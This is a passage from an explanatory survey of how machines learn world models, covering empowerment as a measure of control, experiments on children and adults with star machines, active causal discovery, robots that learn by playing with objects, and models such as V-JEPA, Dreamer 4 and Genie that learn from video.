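Since the agent seeks out errors, random static could trap it too. The playroom has no television, but a similar problem arises when the agent presses an object straight into the floor. The object stays still no matter how hard the agent presses, so the agent can't infer the force from the images. Haber and colleagues tried predicting features instead, as Pathak had done, but were not sure this fully solved the problem.

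### Rewarding control

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. It is the largest mutual information an agent can achieve between its actions and their outcomes. If A is the action and S is what the agent observes afterwards, then

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)],

where the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is high when many outcomes are possible and the agent's choice determines which one occurs. The same formula applies to sequences of actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that over T steps, empowerment can't exceed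 T × log₂(number of actions). An agent with four actions could therefore have at most 6 bits over three steps.

Television static gives an agent no empowerment, because the agent's actions don't affect it. A remote control with 100 numbered channels gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and this doesn't fall as the agent gets to know the channels. An agent that sought only empowerment might therefore hold on to the remote even after it had nothing left to learn from it.

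It might not press the buttons either. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, stresses that the measure concerns what an agent could do, not what it does. So an agent can maximize its empowerment by moving to a place with many options and then using none of them. Empowerment also takes a long time to compute. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that the usual algorithm searches for the best distribution of actions separately for each state, which is too slow for a robot that has to act in real time.

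### The star machines

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested whether people are sensitive to empowerment. They showed participants three machines on a screen, each with a big, a medium and a small slot. When someone drops a star into a slot, the machine produces another star. One machine makes a star whose size matches the slot, one always makes the same size, and one makes a random size. If someone uses the three slots equally often, the empowerment of each machine, in bits, is:

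| Machine | Uncertainty about the size | Uncertainty once the slot is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size follows the slot | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Same size every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

The study included 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. They watched a narrator use every slot three times, and all the stars stayed on the screen. Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and the participants had to make a star smaller than any they had seen. The right choice was the new slot on the machine where smaller slots made smaller stars, and 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose it. The researchers put the chance level at one in three. When participants had to make hats of different sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. Many participants also applied the rule to brightness, using the bigger slots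 to make brighter light bulbs.

These results show that participants understood the machines, but not that they were seeking empowerment. Anyone who needs a star of a particular size and knows how the machines work will choose the one that reliably makes it.

A more direct test was to ask participants which machine they would keep for work or for play. For work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the machine whose output followed the slot. For play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children split about evenly among the three machines, with only 31% choosing it. So the children showed no preference for control when they had no job to do. Perhaps the random machine appealed to them because they thought they could still learn something from it. Nine stars are too few to rule out a hidden pattern, whereas there was nothing more to learn about the other two machines. Saying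 which machine one would keep is also different from playing with it.

In this study, the participants learned from the narrator's interventions. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults put the stars into the slots themselves. One machine controlled size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults chose the right slot out of eight. The two studies' tasks differ too much to show whether acting helped, but people could evidently identify the feature they controlled while another varied at random.

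### Do control and causal knowledge go together?

Yiu and colleagues also argue that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that gaining empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model. Both notions concern what happens when someone changes something, which makes the idea attractive, but both claims have exceptions.

The moon causes the tides, but nobody can move the moon. Yiu and colleagues reply that an intervention need only be conceivable. That is enough to count the moon as a cause, but it doesn't support the claim about empowerment. Someone who learns why the tides rise still can't influence them, so their empowerment over the tides is zero bits before and after. The knowledge may help in other ways. For example, a sailor who can predict high tide can choose when to leave harbour, and so has more control over where the boat ends up. Learners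 also can't change many other causes, including the weather and everything that happened before they were born.

The usual formula also measures what the environment allows, not what the agent knows. A child who has never seen the star machine could make any of the three sizes by choosing a slot, so the formula gives her 1.58 bits before she has learned anything. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually treat empowerment as a feature of the agent's situation, and call for a formal theory connecting it with causal learning.

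Conversely, an agent can control something without knowing how the control works. Suppose a switch turns on two lights, X and Y. The switch might power both directly, or it might power only X, which then triggers Y. The agent has one bit of control in either case. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to flip the switch while keeping X off and see whether Y still came on.

A learner can also appear to control something that it doesn't. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children might start by looking for correlations between actions and outcomes, because mutual information is hard to calculate. But suppose, as before, that a child presses a lever only when she hears the clockwork whirr. Her presses and the duck's appearances match perfectly, so the mutual information in her records can be as high as one bit, even though she doesn't control the duck. Measuring empowerment avoids this mistake,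 because empowerment depends on what would happen if she chose when to press without regard to the whirr.

A reward for empowerment can therefore lead an agent to learn about the causal relations it can use, but it gives the agent little reason to learn about others.

### Experiments that sort objects

None of these rewards requires the agent to work out which variable causes which. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) comes closer by rewarding experiments that reveal a hidden property. The agent tries the same sequence of actions in environments that differ in some unknown way, and it earns a higher reward when the results fall into clearly separate groups.

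Suppose some blocks are heavy and others light. If the agent only looks at the blocks, it gets the same result every time. If it tries to lift them with a fixed force, the light blocks rise and the heavy ones stay down, so the results fall into two groups. Sontakke and colleagues found that their agents learned to use lifting to sort blocks by weight, though nobody had told them about weight. These agents needed about 2.5 times less data than conventional supervised planners.

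The agents sorted each property into only two classes, so a range of weights would become "heavy" and "light". The method also can't overcome confounding in the objects themselves. If every heavy block is also large, the same two groups could reflect weight or size.

### Choosing experiments on causal graphs

Active causal discovery aims to learn the causal graph. The algorithm gives each possible graph a probability, calculates the expected information gain of every available intervention, and carries out the one with the highest gain. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the next intervention. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces this approach to work that Simon Tong, Daphne Koller and Kevin Murphy published in 2001.

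The two lights with override switches show how it works. At the start, the three explanations (X causes Y, Y causes X, or Z causes both) are equally likely, and another entry in the observational record would yield nothing. If the learner turns X on, Y will come on with probability 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 otherwise, or about 0.63 overall. The expected information gain is the uncertainty about Y now, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right explanation:

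0.948 − (0.469 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.125 bits.

Turning Y on would yield just as much, so the algorithm can start with either. If it turns X on five times and Y comes on three of those times, turning X on again would yield about 0.05 bits, and turning Y on about 0.14. The algorithm therefore switches to Y without any special instruction.

Intervening can teach a learner more than watching does, even when the learner already knows the causal graph. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) considers a case in which X affects Y but rarely takes the value 0. If X is 0 in one record out of a hundred, a learner that only watches needs about a hundred records to see one example of how Y behaves when X is 0, while a learner that sets X to 0 gets an example every time.

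Exact calculation is difficult because the number of possible graphs grows extremely fast, from 25 for three variables to 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. The learner would have to consider every graph for each possible result of each intervention, and for each value it could give a variable. Planning several experiments ahead multiplies the work again.

Researchers therefore use approximations, and many algorithms keep only a sample of plausible graphs. In 2021, for example, Nino Scherrer and his colleagues proposed intervening on the variable for which the sampled graphs' predictions differ most. This is similar to Plan2Explore's reward, except that the disagreement is between causal graphs. Another approach, which *DODO* (2025) describes in its review of earlier work, treats the whole series of experiments as one sequential decision problem. A network can then train on many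 simulated graphs and learn a rule for choosing experiments, so it doesn't have to calculate the information gain each time.

### Finding the variables in an image

All these algorithms start with a list of variables. A camera supplies only pixels, so an agent must identify X and Y in the image before it can test whether X causes Y.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) solve part of this problem in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*. Their system learns from labelled images to read variables, such as the tilt of a domino, though people still have to specify the variables. Its readings may be wrong, such as 15 degrees when the true tilt is 20, so the system sets each variable to known values, compares them with its readings, and learns a correction.

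It then works out from observational data which variables are connected, and uses interventions to find the direction of those connections. It follows a simple rule of intervening on the variable with the most undirected connections, instead of calculating the information gain.

In a controlled test with dominoes, the system found the whole graph with 1,800 additional records from interventions. With 1,800 or even 3,600 additional observations instead, it left six connections without a direction. But the rule for choosing interventions did not reduce the number of records needed compared with taking the variables in turn. With only a handful of variables, taking turns soon covers them all, so a good choice might matter more in a larger problem.

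In six of eight simulated settings, the system made fewer mistakes in the graph than two earlier methods. It got the graph exactly right for one set of falling dominoes and for a task of picking up and placing objects. It did much worse on others, including one with a spring.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, describe an agent that also learns the variables themselves. The agent first builds a collection of ways to move, then favours the movements that produce the most clearly different image sequences when a hidden factor differs. If two cubes differ in weight, for example, lifting is a good choice, much as it was for Sontakke's agents. A world model then learns a short list of variables from the resulting images and keeps only those that matter for the task. Agents that collected data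 by moving at random consistently did worst in the comparisons.

The method does not try to recover the whole causal graph, and it needs some help from people. For example, the researchers put two cubes of different weights on the table so that the agent could discover weight.

In a simulated stacking task, the learned variables matched the true position and orientation of the cubes and the gripper almost one to one. But the method did not identify whether the gripper was open or closed, because the difference was too fine for its comparisons to detect. It also missed the size of the objects, which the agent could not change.

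## What have robots learned by playing with objects?

Most agents that play for an intrinsic reward have played in simulation, where nothing wears out and a program can put every object back. A real robot moves slowly, drops things and can break. Researchers have let robots play anyway, because it is hard to simulate exactly how a towel folds or a carrot slips out of a gripper.

### Poking, guided play and free play

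In *Learning to Poke by Poking* (Agrawal, Nair and colleagues, 2016), a robot played by poking objects on a table in random directions for more than 400 hours. It poked 16 objects more than 100,000 times in total, and a camera took a picture before and after each poke. The robot aimed only at points on an object, because most pokes would otherwise have hit nothing.

The researchers trained a network both to infer which poke had come between two pictures and to predict the main features of the second picture from the first picture and the poke, learning the two tasks together. To move an object, the robot compared the scene with a picture of the goal, made the poke that the network suggested, and repeated this up to ten times. It could push objects it had never touched, such as a red cup, much farther than a single poke had moved anything in training.

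But it could not steer around obstacles and pushed them along with the object. Over long distances, a simple program that located the object and poked it towards the goal did about as well as the network. The network was better at turning objects to the right angle, which depends on where one pokes them. So it had learned something about the shapes of objects, though the researchers were still not satisfied with how well it turned them.

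A robot poking at random will rarely open a drawer, so Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, had people control the robot remotely. They moved a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, and did whatever they found interesting. In the same amount of time, this play covered 4.2 times as much of the range of possible interactions as demonstrations of 18 set tasks, and 14.4 times as much as random movement.

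Lynch and colleagues cut the recordings into short pieces, treated the end of each piece as a goal, and trained a policy to reproduce the actions that had led there. With about seven hours of play, this single policy succeeded at the 18 tasks 85.5% of the time. Eighteen separate policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of one task, averaged 70.3%. The demonstrations totaled only about an hour and a half, but a policy trained on 30 minutes of play still reached 71.8%. The researchers tested the policies only at the desk where people had played, and did not train a world model.

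In 2022 Cansu Sancaktar, Sebastian Blaes and Georg Martius had a simulated robot play without a human player. It chose actions whose outcomes several world models disagreed about, much as Plan2Explore does, and the models represented each object separately. After this play, the robot could use the models to plan how to stack blocks and throw objects, with no training on either task. The simulation gave the robot the exact position of every object, which a camera does not.

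More recent robots usually start with a policy that can already follow instructions or imitate people, and they use it to play.

### What demonstrations leave out

Engineers often train a robot's world model on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. The model takes camera images and a planned movement, and generates a video of the predicted result.

A skilled operator closes the gripper only when the carrot is between its fingers, so in nearly every recording the gripper closes and the carrot comes up. Two rules fit these recordings equally well. One is that closing the gripper always lifts the carrot, and the other is that it does so only when the carrot is between the fingers. The rules give different predictions only for grasps that miss, which a good operator rarely makes. More recordings of the same kind will not show which rule is right, and someone who has only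 seen the two levers pressed together has the same problem.

Slips and collisions are even harder to learn. Whether a block slips can depend on a few millimetres or a slightly weaker grip. To learn when a block will slip, a model needs examples of blocks that slip as well as blocks that don't, but successful demonstrations don't include slips.

### A robot that plays overnight

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot's own play could supply the missing examples. The robot arm uses two existing AI models. The first writes a short instruction based on a picture of the table, such as "Put the carrot in the white bowl". The second turns the instruction and the camera images into movements. The researchers also asked for unusual wordings, because a small change in wording can make the second model behave quite differently. The resulting play includes many missed grasps,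 slips and collisions.

The robot could play for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight. It collected 30 hours of play with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy polar bear, a block with a cube, and a towel.

The video model had already learned from general video and from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. Yin and colleagues then trained it on the recordings of play, starting with scenes that looked like successful demonstrations and gradually adding more unusual ones. Without this ordering, the many similar scenes of the arm moving through empty air could dominate the training.

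For comparison, they trained the same model on six hours of demonstrations, and on six hours of a person playing with the objects by remote control. They tested the models on 533 clips, most of which showed robots working under various policies. Each model received the start of a clip and the robot's actions, and generated the rest. The table compares the generated video with the real one using LPIPS, a standard measure of visual difference (lower is better).

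| What happens in the clip | Demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

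With six hours of data, the model trained on robot play had only about 2% lower error than the one trained on demonstrations when the robot succeeded, but 13% to 18% lower error for missed grasps, slides, slips and collisions. The most common mistake of the models trained on human data was "hallucinated success". For example, the gripper misses an object, but the model's video shows the object rising anyway.

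Part of this advantage may come from the choice of test. Of the 533 clips, 122 show the same type of policy that did the playing, so the robot's play probably resembled the test more closely than a person's play did. The advantage is useful to engineers who want to predict what robots will do, but it doesn't show that robot play teaches a model more about carrots and towels in general.

Engineers can use such a model to test a policy without running it on a robot. Yin and colleagues built 18 policies of varying quality and ran each one 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the model. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88. The model trained on human play was the worst at predicting success rates and often generated blurry video, although it had done better than the demonstration model on most kinds of clip. The researchers suspect that varied training data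 can do harm if it doesn't match what the policies do.

A policy can also practise inside the model. Policies trained on ten or fewer demonstrations improved through reinforcement learning in the generated video, with no further practice on the robot. On two real tasks, their success rates rose by up to 65%. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper compares this figure with the original policy in one place and with a policy that practised in the demonstration model in another. Each version had only 20 real trials.

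Practising in a faulty model can make a policy worse. Some policies that practised in the demonstration model learned movements that worked only there, and their real-world success rates fell. Policies could also get worse if they practised too long, because they learned to exploit small errors in the model.

### Is random movement good enough?

Robots can also produce varied data by moving at random, but with a complicated body this rarely leads to anything interesting. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used a robot hand with 22 joints that turns a cube with its fingers. A person wearing a sensor glove first controlled the hand to play with the cube for about 15 minutes. A policy learned to imitate this play, without any goal, then played by itself for about five hours, and a world model learned from the results. To turn the cube to a requested orientation, the system generates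 many playful movements, predicts where each would leave the cube, and chooses the best.

In tests on the real hand, a trial succeeded if the cube came within 0.6 radians (34 degrees) of the requested orientation within two minutes. Random joint movements never succeeded. Play without planning succeeded in 38.3% of trials, compared with 11.4% for a cube that turned at random at the same average speed. With planning, the success rate was 90.0%. The paper describes the hardware results as provisional.

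The world model was not very accurate. After five hours of play, its predictions 50 steps ahead were off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 35 degrees after half an hour. Assuming that the cube would stay still gave an error of 39 degrees. The hand can still succeed because it checks the cube's position and plans again after every short burst of movement.

Varying the movements also helped. In simulation, a policy that always made the same movement in the same situation covered 88% of the possible orientations but only 55% of the transitions between them. A policy that sampled from a range of movements covered 99% of the orientations and 84% of the transitions. The transitions matter more for a world model because they show what an action does.

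*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared random and selective play. In this system, AI agents invent tasks for a simulated robot, write programs to carry them out, and save the parts that work. During selective play, they favour objects and skills they have rarely combined, and tasks at which they expect to succeed about half the time. On new tasks, a simpler agent succeeded 23.2% of the time with no saved programs, 24.7% with programs from 50 rounds of random play, and 32.3% with programs from 50 rounds of selective play. Random play therefore helped very little in this test, though the robot gained a set of skills rather than a predictive model.

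A robot's practice can also produce training data about as useful as human demonstrations. In *Tether* (2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues gave a real robot arm ten demonstrations of each of six tasks, such as moving a toy pineapple from a table to a shelf. The arm then made 1,946 attempts in about 26 hours, and 1,085 succeeded. Policies trained on these successes did about as well as policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations.

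This method discards the 861 failures, which makes sense for a policy that only has to imitate what works. A world model might have learned more from the failures than from the successes. None of these studies trains world models on equal amounts of random movement, demonstrations and play and compares them on a real robot.

### Choosing what to learn from

The robot in Yin and colleagues' study varies its play but doesn't concentrate on what its model gets wrong. The researchers considered rewarding it for actions whose results the model was uncertain about. They found this hard to do reliably, because they would have had to keep updating the model while the robot ran, and the robot's changing behaviour would have been harder to monitor.

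Simulation makes this easier. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) connected a video model to 32 copies of Minecraft. In each copy, the system tries eight random actions, such as walking forward while looking up, from exactly the same situation and measures how badly the model predicts each result. It keeps one of the eight, lets the game continue from there, and trains the model on the recording.

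In a separate test, always keeping the worst prediction made training unstable. The resulting model followed 40.4% of commands, compared with 48.6% when the system chose at random. Large errors may come from a scene that is hard to predict whatever the player does, like the television static that traps an agent rewarded for its prediction errors.

Miao and colleagues therefore split each error into a part due to the scene and a part due to the action. If the eight errors in a forest average 0.8 and the error for looking up is 0.9, the scene accounts for 0.8 and the action for the remaining 0.1. The system pairs hard scenes with easy actions and easy scenes with hard actions, so that neither kind of difficulty dominates the training.

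The eight results also show what different actions would have done in the same situation. The system finds the result of a different action that looks most like the result it kept. Training then moves the model's prediction towards the kept result and away from the similar one. A model that ignores the action and predicts what usually happens in such a scene will do badly at this.

To measure how well the model followed commands, the researchers estimated the camera's movement from its films. They scored each film in short steps and counted a step as correct only if both the player's movement and the change of view matched the command for that step, which was one of 45 possible commands.

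| Training in Minecraft | Commands followed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.0% |
| Random actions | 35.6% |
| Random actions, with paired comparisons | 36.9% |
| Selected actions | 39.3% |
| Selected actions, with paired comparisons | 42.5% |

Training on random actions produced more than half of the total gain, and selection and comparison produced the rest. Selection and comparison had a larger effect on the error in the camera's rotation, which was 36% lower with the full method than with random actions alone. The scores in the table are not comparable with those from the separate test.

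A physical robot could not copy this method exactly, because it can't return to the same situation eight times and has to choose an action before it knows the result. The Minecraft player also only moves and looks around. Miao and colleagues suggest that a simulated robot arm could compare grasping with pushing in the same way, but have not yet tried it.

### What physical play costs

Robots collect real data slowly, and learning by trial and error alone can need a great deal of it. The poking robot averaged about one poke every 14 seconds, and Liang and colleagues' arm made one attempt every 48 seconds. In simulation, He and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning needed 344 million frames to turn the cube about as reliably as their method did with 701,000. At 30 frames a second, that is about 133 days of nonstop practice instead of six and a half hours. The paper's abstract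 presents this simulation result as a real-world one.

Objects also end up where the robot can't use them. Agrawal and colleagues built walls around the table. In Yin and colleagues' system, the model that writes the instructions checks for objects near the edge and has the robot bring them back. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that undo one another, so that putting the pineapple on the shelf prepares for taking it down. People still had to step in five times in 26 hours, mostly because the bowl had landed upside down. Twice the robot accidentally turned the bowl over by squeezing it against the shelf.

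Wild movements can damage a robot, which is one reason He and colleagues did not try ordinary reinforcement learning on the real hand. These papers include little about wear from normal play, so it is hard to judge how serious it is. Yin and colleagues limit how far each joint can move, which protects the robot but also restricts its interventions, so its model gets no evidence of what a hard blow would do. Toys, towels and blocks are also difficult to break, and a robot that plays only with them will learn little about fragile materials such as glass.

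Simulation avoids most of these problems, but what a robot learns there may not work elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried their saved programs on a real arm that had to pick up a cube or put it in a bowl. Successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training a video model on real play avoids the need for a hand-built simulator, but the model still differs from reality, and policies can learn to exploit its errors.

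### Are these models causal?

A model that takes an action as input is not necessarily causal. Remote-controlled demonstrations could mislead it because the operator may react to something the cameras don't show, such as the exact gap between the gripper and the carrot. Recordings of the child and the clockwork have the same problem if they leave out the whirr.

A robot that plays by itself reduces this risk. In Yin and colleagues' study, the robot chose its movements from camera images and instructions based on them, and the video model received much the same images. The model therefore had access to nearly everything that could have influenced both the movement and its result. In Minecraft, the system chose actions at random, which reduces the risk further. But it then selected which results to keep partly by how badly the model had predicted them. In a more random world, this could make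 rare accidents look common.

Both models can predict the results of some behaviour they were not trained on. The model trained on robot play predicted the success rates of 18 other policies fairly well, and the Minecraft model was tested on actions that changed more often than those in its training. Miao and colleagues also gave the Minecraft model starting images from outside the game. In the examples they report, it followed commands better than an earlier version without the Minecraft training. One of these commands was to look up, which is relatively rare in the earlier version's training data. But looking up shifts the view in much the same way in any scene, so a model can get it right without knowing how objects behave.

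Yin and colleagues also tested the model on objects the robot had never handled. As they added more kinds of objects to the play, the LPIPS error fell from 0.099 to 0.071 for new fruit and from 0.098 to 0.064 for new blocks. Most of the improvement came from the first third of the added objects. The model therefore seems to have learned something about contact that applies to more than one object. However, LPIPS measures visual similarity, so a video can score well and still get a small but decisive detail wrong.

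These tests vary what the robot or player does, or which objects and scenes are involved, but they don't change the situation in other ways, such as by filling the bowl with sand or fastening the carrot to the table. A causal model with separate variables for weight and grip could be used to work out the effects of such changes. A video model has no such list of variables, so nobody can simply read off which one affects which. In Goddu and Gopnik's terms, what these models have learned is first-personal, meaning that it covers the results of the robot's or player's own actions. The tests don't show that it extends to changes with other causes.

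## How far can a machine get by learning from recordings?

Robots that play collect data slowly, but people have already uploaded millions of hours of video, much of which shows someone handling objects. A machine that could learn most of its world model from these recordings would need to act only to learn the rest. Some of the best evidence that a machine can learn much of a world model by watching comes from passive pretraining, which means training on recorded video or text before, or instead of, any interaction.

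### Physics from video alone

V-JEPA, a system from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it, called a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the hidden pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

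In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test infants. They used pairs of matching videos, except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They counted a system as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other tests. A system that predicted pixels and two that answered in words, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance.

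V-JEPA had no built-in knowledge of objects, so Garrido and colleagues argue that a learner can acquire expectations about them without the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. The result shows that watching can be enough to learn some of these expectations, though infants may still acquire them differently.

V-JEPA did worse at events in which one object acts on another. A version trained on instructional videos was much better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had vanished or had nothing to support it. But it was not significantly better at detecting that an object had passed through something solid or that a collision was physically implausible. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the system processes too few frames per second to capture such events.

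Even the good results disappeared on a harder test. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used IntPhys2, which adds changing shadows, more natural obstructions and moving cameras. A version of the newer V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%, while people score 96%. The system's average errors for the possible and impossible videos were often nearly the same, so a little noise could change the answer. The low score may therefore be partly due to a crude measure.

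Su and colleagues also trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50%, so training on what children see did not help by itself. A child awake for 12 hours a day sees that much in less than six weeks, and the children also knew how they were moving their heads and hands, which the video does not record. The researchers suggest adding data about movement but have not tested this.

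### A robot arm and 62 hours of data

V-JEPA predicts what a video will show, but not what would happen if an agent did something else. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used a second stage of training to add this ability. They first trained a larger encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a robot dataset also used to train the PlayWorld model. This predictor takes the current image, the position of a robot arm and the arm's next movement, and predicts the representation of the next image.

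The researchers give the arm a task by showing the system a picture of the goal. The system generates hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each, and searches further around those that come closest to the goal. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, then the system looks again and makes a new plan. Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to the training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot actions, in 20 trials per task.

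| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and V-JEPA 2 did better with far less robot data. But Octo imitates while V-JEPA 2 plans, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the video. Training the same predictor with and without the million hours of video would be a fairer test.

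The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on DROID. Choosing each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and the robot never managed to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere.

V-JEPA 2 still needed people to supply pictures of two intermediate steps for the last two tasks in the table. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked. The system's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it planned.

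The 62 hours are recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, including failures and successes, so they are interventional data that someone else produced. The system could learn from the video what scenes look like and how they tend to change, but it needed these recordings to learn what a command to the arm does.

Recent work builds on the same division. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps Meta's video encoder fixed and concentrates on the predictor that takes actions as input. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites research that attributes this approach's success in planning to the model taking actions as input and predicting representations instead of pixels.

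### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. The researchers trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their key presses and mouse movements (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Its world model first learned to predict what the screen would show after each action. The agent then practised inside the model by reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it in the real game.

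In 1,000 one-hour games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games. This is poor by human standards, since experienced players need 20 minutes on average to find one, but no earlier agent had found diamonds by learning only from recordings.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version of Dreamer that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by playing, without any human data. Every agent that the researchers trained in the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. This result isn't directly comparable to Dreamer 4's, because the earlier agent could craft an item with a single command, while Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse and keyboard.

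In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how much of the data needs to include actions. They trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only some of those hours. They measured how closely its predictions matched real recordings, on a scale from 0% for a model trained with no actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, or about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%.

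The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to worlds where it had been given no actions. Besides its main world, Minecraft has two others, the Nether and the End, with different landscapes and blocks. The researchers gave the model video from all three but actions only from the main one. In the other two, its predictions reached 76% and 80% on the same two measures.

This is strong evidence that a learner can get most of its predictive knowledge from watching and connect it to actions with a little extra data. However, the people in the unlabelled videos pressed the same keys as those in the labelled ones. Someone slicing bread in an internet video has a different body from a robot, so the robot may learn less from its own recordings about how to use what it sees.

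### Inferring the missing actions

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), also from Google DeepMind, learns from 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the players' actions. One network takes the frames so far and the next frame, and picks one of eight codes to describe the change. Another network is trained to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. With eight codes, the first network can pass on at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per frame, far too little to describe the whole picture. Training therefore favours codes for the most important changes that can't be predicted from the earlier frames.

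In a platform game, the player's choice is usually the most important thing the earlier frames don't reveal, so the codes come to stand for actions such as moving left or jumping. After training, a person can play inside the model by picking codes. Each code has a consistent effect across scenes, although a new player has to learn the effects by trying the codes. Bruce and colleagues also trained a model on robot videos without the recorded actions, and its codes came to stand for movements such as down, up and left.

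To turn the codes into real button presses, an agent needs some recordings labelled with the true actions. Bruce and colleagues used the codes to imitate an expert in a game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. With as few as 200 labelled examples, the imitator did as well as one given all the expert's actions. *VideoWorld* (2025) extended the use of inferred actions to tasks that require reasoning and planning.

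But a code may describe a change that an agent can't cause. Suppose a system like Genie learned from videos of the box in which hidden clockwork moves both the lever and the duck. It might well use one code for "lever down and duck up". Someone playing inside the model could then raise the duck at will, although pressing the lever on the real box doesn't raise it. The method works best when an agent causes most of the unpredictable changes on the screen.

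### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A machine can also learn from recordings how to experiment. Andrew Lampinen and his colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They wrote an expert program that experimented on systems of five variables, A to E, with a different causal graph each time. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best intervention. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from recordings, without acting during training.

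In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, D was part of the strongest influence on E, and the network now had to carry out the interventions itself. It still earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had been followed by the highest value of E. In another experiment, the systems had ten variables, and a cue showed which five mattered. The network learned to test only the relevant variables, even in combinations it had never seen.

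This is consistent with the theory that observational data usually can't settle causal questions, because the recordings contained interventions and showed which variable the expert had set each time. From them, the network passively learned how to experiment and how to use the results. It learned the causes in each new system from its own interventions during the test, and further experiments showed that merely observing the new system was not enough.

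The training data were also unusually good, because the expert was close to optimal and the network never had to see the same recording twice. Most human records are less systematic, and many leave out failed experiments. The study found that explanations in plain language could help when the training data were confounded. This may matter for language models, because much of their training text explains why things happened.

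### Mistaking a symptom for a cause

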